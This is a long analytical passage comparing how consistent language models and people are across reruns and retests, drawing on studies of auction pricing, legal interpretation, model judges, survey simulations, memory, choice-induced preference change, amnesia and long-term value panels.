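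Feng and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each seller's prices, which measures how widely they are scattered. A seller who always sets the same price scores 0 bits, and one who uses four prices equally often scores 2. The models rarely exceeded 1.2 bits, while about three-quarters of people scored above 2. The game had four possible numbers of bidders, so a seller with a fixed price for each would score at most 2 bits. Most people were therefore not just following a rule of that kind. They could have been wavering, but they also saw their profit after every round and may have been learning from it or experimenting.

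Feng and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times with each model, and the results correlated above 0.99. There is no comparable figure for humans, because no person played the same 60 rounds twice. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, Nanyang Technological University's summary for businesses, nevertheless describes the result as models repeating their decisions in identical scenarios while humans vary widely. It also says that models overreact to small changes in a situation, but in the auction, at least, people responded more than the models did once there were more than four bidders.

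The models' uniformity also depended on the prompt. When Feng and colleagues showed a model the first 30 rounds of a real person's prices and asked it to continue in the same way, the entropy of its prices roughly doubled. It still stayed below the entropy of the most variable people's prices, which exceeded 4 bits.

### Changing the wording or the facts

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment presented an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not, whereas the opposite was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of a group of students.

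This comparison uses average reactions to different versions of a case, so it is relevant to the variance between states but doesn't measure the noise in either the judges or the model. If we count the sympathetic portrait as irrelevant, the professional judges were more sensitive than the model to an irrelevant change in the case.

Models do much worse in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). Some American judges have asked chatbots what a word in a contract ordinarily means. In one case, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, each worded in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the person was covered, whether he was *not* covered, and whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered.

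Only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. Even GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave conflicting answers to two randomly chosen wordings 31% of the time. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the researchers read each judgment from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the research, also concludes that models do not give stable interpretations.

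Awkward wordings partly explain the instability. Four of the nine wordings produced 67% of the answers that departed from a model's usual judgment on a dispute, and three of those four relied on disagreement or negation. Without those four, models were unanimous on 33% of combinations. Most of the models were also small, and many were trained only to predict text or follow simple instructions, so current assistants may do better.

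The study also includes answers from about 30 people on each dispute. They all saw the same wording, so the data measure how much people differ from one another but not how much rewording would sway them. People also have trouble with double negatives. Giving the same people all nine wordings over several weeks would be a fairer test than any comparison so far.

In this study too, a model could answer consistently without answering sensibly. With the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Most of those answers would probably survive a rerun or a small edit, but they show no sign that the models considered the facts.

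### Are automated judges consistent by design?

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied a Gemini model that rates recordings of customer-service calls. They describe it as "architecturally more consistent" than people, because it has no equivalent of fatigue, mood or a gradually changing idea of what the scale means. Their evidence about people is that the average ratings of their three human raters differed by as much as 1.12 points on a five-point scale.

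Language models have no moods, which removes some causes of variance between states but does not reduce variance within a state. The Gemini model ran at a temperature of 1, so its ratings involved random draws, and the argument from design includes no estimate of how much those draws mattered. Some models used as judges, such as Llama 3.1, are very noisy. The gap of 1.12 points is level noise between people, so each rater could still be consistent.

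Differences between people are best compared with differences between models, and Sayyad and colleagues report one. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the clarity of the audio 0.20 points below the human average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1.52 points below. The two models were further apart on clarity than any two human raters. Replacing one model with another may therefore shift a company's scores more than changing raters would, and Sayyad and colleagues advise rechecking the scores after every switch.

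The best comparison of different models with different people is a Thai study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026). Three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam. For each essay, the examiners and models received the same question, official grading rules and reference answer. On the ten essays where the rules were clear, the three examiners agreed with one another as well as a panel of three leading models did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for both).

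The other five essays answered a question on which some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules did not state how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Alpha among the examiners fell to −0.34 on this question, which is worse than chance. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one.

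Models are probably more alike than examiners are, but a larger human panel could change that conclusion. One of the three examiners adopted the strict reading, and none of the 26 models did. If a third of all examiners shared that reading, and models were as varied as examiners, the chance that none of 26 models would adopt it would be about 1 in 38,000. But three examiners are too few to show that the true share is a third. If it were 5%, a panel of three would include a strict examiner about one time in seven, and 26 models would include none about one time in four.

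Each examiner graded each essay once, so this study does not measure occasion noise. But the strict examiner marked down several essays for the same omission, which looks more like a lasting view than occasion noise. Adding more examiners to the average might recover that view, but adding more models would not.

### The same people, two weeks later

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build models that imitate particular people. It also provides the only data that allow a close comparison between a model's reruns and people's own repeats. An automated interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running study of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire and played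 five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games.

Park and colleagues first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The model received a person's interview transcript, with or without her other survey answers, and predicted the answers that were not in its input. They ran these simulations twice with identical settings for 200 participants.

| Share of identical answers | Simulation, two runs | Same people, two weeks apart |
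|---|---|---|
| 150 questions on attitudes and background | 95–96% | 80% |
| 44 personality items | 91–92% | 58% |
| Choices in five economic games | 87–89% | 53% |

This comparison uses the variation in each person's repeated answers, not the spread between people. It isn't entirely fair, because the prompt was identical in both runs, while the participants had two more weeks of experience before their retest. To match the human retest, the researchers could have interviewed each person again and built the second simulation from the new transcript. They tried several prompts and levels of reasoning effort on 64 participants, and accuracy stayed at about 72%, but two equally accurate prompts can still produce different answers to many individual questions.

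On the attitude questions, people changed 20% of their answers and the simulations changed 4 to 5%. People in an unchanged state would vary as little as the simulations only if less than about a quarter of the human variation were momentary and the rest came from changes of state. For the personality items and the games, the threshold is also between a fifth and just over a quarter.

The real share is probably higher than that. The casino guesses suggested about 40%, and at that share people would change 8% of their attitude answers, 17% of their personality answers and 19% of their choices in the games. Those rates are still one and a half to two times the simulations' rates. Jenke and King's repeats within a single survey also suggest that momentary noise is large. So people probably vary more than this model on these questions, even when their state hasn't changed, but by much less than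 the table implies.

This result is for a model predicting someone else's answers from a long transcript. A model answering the same questions as itself has much less information to use, and might vary more.

### Is a person's own consistency a ceiling?

Park and colleagues use the two-week retest mainly as a benchmark for accuracy. Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers matched 72.8% of people's attitude answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own when retested. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 92%, which makes the simulations look almost as good as asking the person again.

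The rate at which people repeat their own answers on a retest is a sensible benchmark for a simulation of them, but a simulation can exceed it. If someone picks patient A for the kidney with a probability of 86% each time, her answers on two occasions will agree 76% of the time. A simulation that always predicts A will be right 86% of the time.

The same holds with any number of options. If a person gives answer *k* with probability *pₖ*, independently on each occasion, her retest agreement is Σ*pₖ*². The best possible prediction is her most likely answer, which is correct with probability *p*ₘₐₓ, and

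Σ*pₖ*² ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ ≤ √(Σ*pₖ*²)

An average retest agreement of 79.5% therefore puts the true ceiling between 79.5% and 89%. At the upper end, the simulation's 72.8% would be 82% of what is possible. If people remembered some of their earlier answers, the retest rate is too high and the ceiling may be lower. The ceiling could also be higher, because the interviews took place in the same round as the first survey. A simulation built from an interview may reflect a passing worry that also influenced the person's first survey answers but was gone two weeks later.

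Ratios of this kind also make weak simulations look better than they are. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the retest rate. From that baseline, the best prompted simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance to the retest rate and less than half of the distance to a ceiling of 89%. An open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

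In the economic games, the simulations did no better than a guess of the average choice for everyone. Human noise explains only part of this failure. Within each game, people's choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44 on average, while the interview simulation's choices correlated with theirs at 0.11. Park and colleagues correct for noise on both sides by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities:

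corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulation)

The correction raises 0.11 only to 0.19. For attitude questions with ordered answers, it raises the combined simulation's correlation from 0.64 to 0.74.

Human noise also affects how we should read the common complaint that simulated samples give answers that are too uniform. On the ordered attitude questions, the combined simulation's answers had 0.87 times the spread of real people's answers. But real people's answers on any one day include occasion noise. With a retest correlation of 0.76, lasting differences between people account for 76% of the variance, so their spread is √0.76, or 0.87, times the total spread. A simulation that captured everyone's lasting views perfectly and left out the noise would have shown the same narrowing. The exact match is partly luck, because the simulation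 also makes mistakes about individuals, but we should expect some narrowing from a good predictor.

Researchers who want a simulated sample to vary as much as a real one could draw each answer at random from the person's estimated probabilities, but this would make the simulation less accurate. For the woman choosing between kidney patients, accuracy would fall from 86% to 76%.

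## Does remembering earlier answers make people look steadier than they are?

Memory makes people look somewhat steadier. Some people repeat an answer because they remember it, which hides their variation from the researcher. Others come to prefer whatever they chose before, which makes their later choices actually steadier, though well-controlled experiments find only a small effect. People with severe amnesia could show how consistent people are without memory, but the evidence from them is limited, and some of it suggests that people vary little.

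### Copying an answer or being changed by it

Suppose a woman gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and again on Thursday. She may have remembered Monday's answer and repeated it to save effort or to avoid contradicting herself. Her judgment is then as noisy as before, but the researcher can't see the noise. Or choosing A on Monday may have led her to care more about years of life gained. In that case she has become steadier, and she might pick A on Thursday even if she had forgotten Monday's answer.

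Copying is easy to correct for if we know how common it is. If a share *m* of people copy their first answer, and everyone else answers afresh with a probability *p* of picking A:

observed reversal rate = (1 − *m*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For a *p* of 86%, the reversal rate is 24% if nobody copies and 18% if a quarter of people do.

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people at the end of a survey to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. About 60% succeeded. Someone with a firm opinion can give the same answer again without remembering the first one, and the researchers attributed only 17% of the successes to memory. People remembered just as well after longer gaps within the survey, and a one-minute task of judging whether sentences were grammatical did not make them forget.

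These figures suggest that copying hides only a modest part of the variation. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of people changed their answer within minutes. If 17% of all respondents copied their earlier answer, then 28% of the rest changed theirs. The share who copied could be higher, because the gap between answers was shorter, or lower, because people who can recall an answer don't always rely on it.

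People may also be most likely to repeat a remembered answer when their answers would vary little anyway. Schwarz and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris, in which people remembered their extreme answers better than their moderate ones, and people with extreme opinions probably waver less. In that study, the effect of memory on moderate answers disappeared after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they were not. A week should therefore be long enough for the effect to disappear for an ordinary survey question, such as a rating of the postal service, but a story about smothering a baby is much easier to remember.

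People also differ in how much they want to be consistent. Those who score high on a questionnaire about preferring consistency have higher test-retest reliability on other questionnaires. They may copy their earlier answers more, or their opinions may really be steadier.

### A first answer that decides the rest

A person's first answer can be largely arbitrary and still shape all the later ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

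Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Each fifth contained only 11 students, so these averages are rough, but the effect was statistically significant for all six products. Depending on the product, the number explained between 10% and 27% of the variance in prices. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

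Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a student whose number ends in 25. She thinks the ordinary bottle of wine is worth somewhere between $5 and $30, and the rare one between $10 and $50. She could answer either way when asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she says yes, she commits herself to valuing it at $25 or more, and the rare bottle at more than that. Her later prices will be in a sensible order, but they all depend on a first answer that could easily have been no.

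Experience did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. Beforehand, some had considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60, and the gap did not shrink over nine rounds. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

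The first number even affected later answers more than the most recent one did. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the last noise, students given the rising order asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90, while those given the falling order asked for 63 cents after considering 10.

Because the first number each person saw was random, the gap between the groups estimates how differently the same person would have answered after first seeing another number. Retesting one person would miss this variation. She would name similar prices each time, and a researcher could easily conclude that she had a fixed value in mind. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her earlier choices and avoids contradicting them will appear to have stable preferences, whether or not she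 does.

But the first number had no detectable effect on how annoying people found the noise compared with nuisances such as missing a bus, or on whether they would rather hear it or have a finger squeezed in a vise. It did change how much of one thing people would trade for another, even when no money was involved. People who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

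Trade-offs were also the unsteady part of people's kidney decisions. But decisions about kidneys are very different from decisions about vinegar, and each of the noise experiments covered a single session, so they don't show that an arbitrary first answer lasts for weeks.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household appliances, let each woman choose one of two that she had rated about equally, and then asked for new ratings. The chosen appliance's rating rose and the rejected one's fell. Psychologists call the rise plus the fall the spread, and for decades they took it as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

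Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that 100 people each give two posters a rating of 7. Ratings are noisy, so most people don't like the two posters exactly equally. Say that half of them really like the first poster better by 2 points and half like the second better by 2 points, and that everyone picks the one she likes. When they rate the posters again, the new noise averages out, and the chosen posters come out 2 points ahead. In general, if the first ratings are equal and preferences are fixed:

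expected spread = average true value of chosen items − average true value of rejected items

This is above zero whenever people tend to choose what they like. The effect depends on occasion noise in the first ratings, and Chen and Risen found a lot of it. Their participants ranked 15 art prints twice in one session, and 23% reversed the order of the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth.

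To measure the artifact, they asked some participants to choose between those two prints before the second ranking and others to choose afterwards, when the choice could not have changed the preferences they had already reported.

| Spread, in places moved | Choice before second ranking | Choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 80 people | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study, 100 people | 1.94 | 0.94 |

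The difference in the first study was not statistically significant. In the second study, people knew they would receive the poster they chose, and the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.06). Even in that study, about half of the spread appeared without any earlier choice.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem behind the objection is incorrect as Chen and Risen state it, although a version holds under narrower conditions. But the experiments don't depend on the theorem, because the spread appeared in people who had not yet chosen.

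Another way to avoid the artifact is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed for two milliseconds, but were actually shown nonsense strings of letters. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them.

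Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that corrected for the artifact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of mostly uncorrected work had found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a later meta-analysis of artifact-free experiments by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, also concludes that the effect is real.

An effect of that size would make people only slightly more consistent. Suppose someone picks patient A over patient B 86% of the time, and each choice shifts her preference towards the option she picked by 0.26 standard deviations of her own noise. After choosing A, she would choose A again 91% of the time, and after choosing B, she would go back to A 79% of the time. Her reversal rate would fall from 24% to 19%. This is only an illustration, because the published figure is in standard deviations of measured changes across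 people and was not derived from choices about kidneys.

### Defending a choice they never made

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall study the effect of earlier choices by misleading people about what they chose. In their choice blindness experiments, a participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, shows her the face she turned down, and asks her to explain why she chose it. Many participants give reasons.

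In a 2013 study, participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they later saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. The kind of selection Chen and Risen describe should have the opposite effect, because people presumably liked the rejected faces less to begin with. Another kind of selection may still contribute, because people are probably less likely to notice a swap when they hardly preferred either face, and they would often reverse such close choices anyway.

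If the effect is real, people can become consistent with a choice somebody else made for them. Their later answers would be steady without reflecting what they first preferred.

### Bringing moral judgments into line

People also change their moral judgments to make them more consistent. In *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, the two judgments differed in 62% of pairs. Everyone then judged the cases again under one of three conditions. The inconsistency score is the sum of the gaps within the five pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 25.

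| Second round | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Both cases of a pair together | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Together, after a prompt about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 |

In the study, people also narrowed 63% of the gaps and closed 46% completely. Those percentages overstate deliberate revision because they cover only pairs that were inconsistent in the first round. Some of these gaps were large by chance and would have narrowed by chance too. The averages in the table avoid this problem because they include every pair, and noise alone would have left them about the same.

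Seeing the cases together helped, but about two-thirds of that improvement also occurred when people judged them one at a time. These people may have remembered their answer to the matching case or settled on a principle that covered both. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent made no significant further difference.

Anyone who reconciles two inconsistent judgments has to change at least one of them, and an ordinary retest would count that change as instability. The person may be steadier afterward, but the reported scores cover only two rounds. They also don't show which judgment changed. If that depends on which case came first, two people with the same initial leanings could end up with opposite but internally consistent views.

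Even so, many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had openly recognised. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with British samples in which people spotted inconsistency more readily in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. A person's impression that her values are steady is therefore weak evidence that they are.

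Remembering earlier conduct can also make people behave less consistently. Barque-Duran (2015) describes research on "moral balancing", in which people who have just behaved well or badly become less likely to behave the same way again. For example, someone who remembers giving to charity in the morning may feel free to refuse in the afternoon.

### People who cannot remember what they chose

A person who forgets each answer completely before giving the next would come closer to a re-run than any ordinary participant. Some people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new conscious memories, forget almost this completely.

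Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, asked 12 amnesic patients and 12 people of similar age to rank 15 art prints, choose between two pairs, and rank the prints again. The comparison group remembered whether they had chosen or rejected a print 91% of the time, counting only prints they correctly recognised as part of the choice. The patients were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the gap in rank between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the comparison group. The researchers concluded that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't remember making it.

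Chen and Risen disagree, because their own participants showed a spread before they had made any choice they could remember. Lieberman and colleagues also included prints that nobody chose between, and the spread for those was close to zero. But selection could not have produced a spread there, because without a choice the researchers couldn't tell which of those prints each person really preferred, so the result does not answer the objection.

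Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with 12 other amnesic patients, using the corrected design. Participants rated holiday destinations twice and chose between them either before or after the second rating. The patients' ratings spread just as much when they chose after the second rating, so their large spread was not evidence of a real change. In both patients and healthy people, choosing first increased the spread only for choices they later remembered correctly.

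This result also has a weakness, because most of the choices counted as remembered may have been lucky guesses. The patients were scored as remembering 27% of their choices, and guessing would give 25%. People who can't remember may also guess that they chose whatever they like now. If a forgotten choice had changed someone's preference, that guess would tend to be right, and the choice would count as remembered. To address this, Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered only if the person also reported remembering it, and they got the same pattern.

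If they are right, the two effects of memory are more alike than they seem. People would treat a remembered choice as evidence of what they like, and the change in preference would disappear once they forgot the choice. A healthy person's steadiness would then depend partly on remembering her earlier choices, even when she isn't simply copying an answer.

### Are people without memory less consistent?

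These studies mainly tested whether choosing changes preferences. For occasion noise, a more relevant measure is how often amnesic patients contradict themselves when they answer the same question again. In Chen and Risen's first study, healthy participants ranked prints twice, and their two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 when they made no choice between those prints in the meantime. A similar correlation in amnesic patients would suggest that memory contributes little to this kind of consistency.

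Lieberman and colleagues collected suitable data, because their patients ranked one set of prints twice without choosing between them. But the published averages can't show how steady each patient was. If a print rises three places for one patient and falls three for another, the average shift is zero, although both patients changed their rankings.

Small samples would be a problem even with the right measure. If patients differ in response stability as much as people did on the hard kidney pairs, a comparison of 12 patients with 12 healthy people would need a gap of about 11 percentage points to stand out from chance. It could detect a fall from 86% to 70%, but would probably miss a fall to 80%.

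Brain damage also makes the results harder to interpret. Half of Lieberman and colleagues' patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, which often follows years of heavy drinking and can affect more than memory. If such patients gave erratic answers, the cause might be damage to their judgment rather than forgetting their earlier answers. Finding them as consistent as healthy people would be more informative, because it would mean that neither the forgetting nor the damage had made their answers noticeably noisier.

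A patient who has consciously forgotten her previous attempt may still keep a feeling of familiarity or a habit from it, and her mood and tiredness carry over. Her answers are therefore less independent than separate runs of a language model.

### The same question every few minutes

Transient global amnesia may be the closest thing to a human re-run. People with it suddenly lose the ability to form new memories, usually for several hours. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, they retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds but are awake and can talk and even cook. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, adds that language and reasoning remain intact.

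Patients with transient global amnesia ask questions such as "What time is it?" or "How did I get here?", forget the answer, and ask again. *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus*, a case report, calls this behaviour "stereotyped". If people varied a lot when restarted from nearly the same state, we would expect a patient's remarks to differ more from one cycle to the next. The repetition suggests low noise, which counts against the idea that people look stable mainly because nobody can rerun them.

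This is weak evidence, though, because the question is so easy. Almost anyone who doesn't know why she is in a hospital will ask how she got there. As with the easy kidney pairs, a patient could be perfectly consistent here and still change her answer on a hard choice.

The descriptions are also clinical impressions rather than counts. Doctors and relatives are likely to notice a repeated question more than a new one, and they may give the same reply each time, which makes the conversation repeat. The repetition could also be partly a symptom of the disorder, in which case it is weak evidence about healthy people.

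A better test would use hard choices. A researcher could show a patient the same two closely matched options every five minutes for two hours, which would give about 24 answers. If she picked one option 86% of the time, that estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, assuming the answers were independent. Frightened patients in an emergency department would be poor candidates, but people with lasting amnesia could take part over many sessions.

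Even a perfect version of the experiment would restart only the last few minutes. The patient would have the same upbringing and most of the same lifelong memories in every repetition, so her answers could not show what she would value if her earlier life had gone differently.

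## Is the stability of human values partly an artifact of seeing only one life?

The stability may be partly an artifact, but only in a limited sense. Adults' values stay fairly steady for a decade or more, far longer than anyone remembers a questionnaire answer, so the steadiness seems to be real. It is much less clear whether the same person, started again from childhood, would have come to hold the same values. Researchers cannot find that out just by observing people, however many they observe, because each person lives only once.

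### The argument from a single life

A trajectory is one actual sequence of states and choices, such as a person's life or a single long conversation with a language model. The spread across re-runs is how much outcomes would differ if the same system started many times from the same state. With these two terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. To find out how much chance affects what a system does, we have to start it many times from the same state and compare the outcomes.
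2. Experimenters can do this with a language model, and its answers often differ between runs.
3. Nobody can do it with a person. Each of us has one trajectory, and answering a question changes the person who answers the next one.
4. Along one trajectory, memory, habit and commitment make later choices resemble earlier ones.
5. A person could therefore look steady all her life even if re-runs would have given her quite different values.
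6. So a steady life is weak evidence of a small spread across re-runs, and we shouldn't conclude from it that people's values are more stable than a model's.

The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is only that some evidence is weak. To show that the stability of human values is partly an artifact, we would also need evidence that the spread across re-runs is large.

Philosophers have imagined replaying part of a person's life, but to study free will. In a passage quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen has God replay the moment at which Alice chose between lying and telling the truth. In his invented figures, she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, and he expects that anyone watching would attribute the outcome of the next replay to chance. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, sets out the patterns that replays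 could show, including one in which the proportion of replays with a given choice settles somewhere between none and all. Because van Inwagen's replays begin just before the choice, they would show how noisy one decision is. Learning whether Alice could have grown up caring less about honesty would require replaying her life from childhood.

### Three hypotheses about steady people

People's values may vary greatly and only look steady, because people repeat remembered answers or because nobody asks them often enough to notice. Or their values may vary little, so that nearly every re-run of a person's life would end with much the same ones. Or each life may settle into steady values that could have been different, just as someone who grows up speaking Dutch will speak it all her life but could just as well have grown up speaking Thai.

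| If people | Asked again years later, first answer forgotten | Started again from last week | Started again from early childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| only look steady | Different answers | Different answers | Different values |
| vary little | Similar answers | Similar answers | Similar values |
| settle, but could have settled elsewhere | Similar answers | Similar answers | Different values |

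Different hypotheses may hold for close calls and for broad priorities. People waver on close calls, since they reversed about one in seven of their judgments on the moral dilemmas within a week. The question is harder for broad priorities, such as how much someone cares about security or other people.

### An urn and a coin

Two toy models make the difference between one life and many re-runs easier to see.

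The first is the Pólya urn. Start with one black ball and one red ball. Draw a ball at random, put it back together with another of the same colour, and repeat. If the first ball is black, the urn then holds two black balls and one red, so the chance of drawing black again is two-thirds. After *n* draws:

probability that the next ball is black = number of black balls / (*n* + 2)

The share of black balls can represent how strongly someone favors her career over her family, and each draw can represent a choice that strengthens whichever preference led to it.

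In the textbook *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, Pal and Mesikepp (2025) simulated several runs of 1,000 draws from an urn. The share of black balls varied a lot at first and changed very little after about 100 draws, but it settled at a different level in each run. They prove that in the long run every share is equally likely, so an urn is as likely to end up close to 5% black as close to 50%.

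An example with three draws shows why. The sequence black, black, red has a probability of ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12. The sequence black, red, black has a probability of ½ × ⅓ × ½, which is also 1/12, and so does red, black, black. The probability of drawing exactly two black balls is therefore 3/12, or 1/4. The probability of drawing three is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, also 1/4. By symmetry, the probabilities of drawing one black ball and of drawing none are each 1/4 too. For any number of draws, every possible number of black balls is equally likely.

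The second model is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The tosses keep varying throughout a run, but every run has the same long-run frequency of heads, 70%, so the spread of that frequency across re-runs is zero.

The average over time in one run equals the average across re-runs for the coin, but usually not for the urn. One urn may settle permanently at 20% black, while the average across re-runs is 50%. Someone who watched only that urn would see a stable bias toward red and could easily conclude that it was built in.

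Retesting a settled urn would also miss part of the variation. If *x* is an urn's final share of black balls, two late draws from that urn differ with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which averages one-third across all possible urns, compared with one-half for two late draws from separate runs. In the earlier terms of variation within and between states, an urn's early history is a state that stays the same in every retest.

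How much re-runs differ depends on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the general result, which includes the even spread of final shares from one ball of each colour as a special case. Starting with 50 of each colour, the final shares have a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. People whose values would vary little across re-runs and people who could have settled elsewhere may therefore be two ends of a scale. Strong inborn tendencies would act like a large starting number of balls, so early luck would have little effect.

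Suppose each person is a coin whose bias is set at random before birth, with every bias equally likely, and never changes. Pal and Mesikepp prove that such coins produce sequences with exactly the same probabilities as the urn does. So someone who studies people can't tell, from one life or even a million, whether a leaning grew out of early luck or was there from the start.

Interfering with the process can show whether early events affect later ones. If someone makes the first ball drawn from the urn black, the expected final share of black balls rises to two-thirds, and if they make it red, the share falls to one-third. Forcing a coin's first toss to come up heads doesn't affect later tosses. The most useful human evidence therefore comes from experiments that impose a random early influence and check later whether its effect lasts. When Ariely and colleagues had people consider a random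 price first, it continued to influence the prices they gave later, as the first ball does in the urn, but only within a single session.

### Following people's values for years

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. In seven surveys, participants reported how important they found nine values, such as security, power and hedonism. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last.

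Surveys one year apart correlated at about 0.54 and surveys three years apart at about 0.53. Both correlations look low for something that people are supposed to keep for life. But real change would have accumulated and made the three-year correlation clearly lower, so most of the inconsistency must be noise.

A rough calculation can separate real change in values from occasion-to-occasion noise. The correlation was 0.53 between successive surveys, which were two years apart on average, and 0.44 over 12 years. If real change lowers the correlation by the same proportion every year, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.55 for an immediate retest in which nobody remembered their earlier answers. Dividing 0.44 by 0.55 gives 0.8 as the correlation between people's lasting values at the start and end of the 12 years. Remembered answers can hardly explain that much stability, so it is hard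 to defend the idea that people's broad priorities only look stable.

Values were less stable in the youngest generation, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, than among baby boomers, with 0.47. We would expect this from the urn, because early draws change the share most. We would also expect it if young people take time to develop values they would have reached anyway.

The direction in which values change gives us a little evidence about how much re-runs of one person would differ. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. On average, people came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. If nearly everyone changes in the same direction with age, re-runs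 of one person would probably do so too. This shared trend would make people's values less constant over time without making the re-runs differ more from each other.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, asked whether changed answers last. They took 183 questions from the General Social Survey that the same Americans had answered three times, about two years apart. In one model, each person has a fixed baseline and every answer departs from it only briefly:

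answer = fixed baseline + temporary noise

In the other explanation, a change in one survey carries over into the next. Across 536 sets of answers, the fixed baseline was the better explanation in 71% and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting change was the better explanation in all three panels for only three questions. One of them was whether there is a gun in the home, which is reassuring about the method because changes in gun ownership tend to last.

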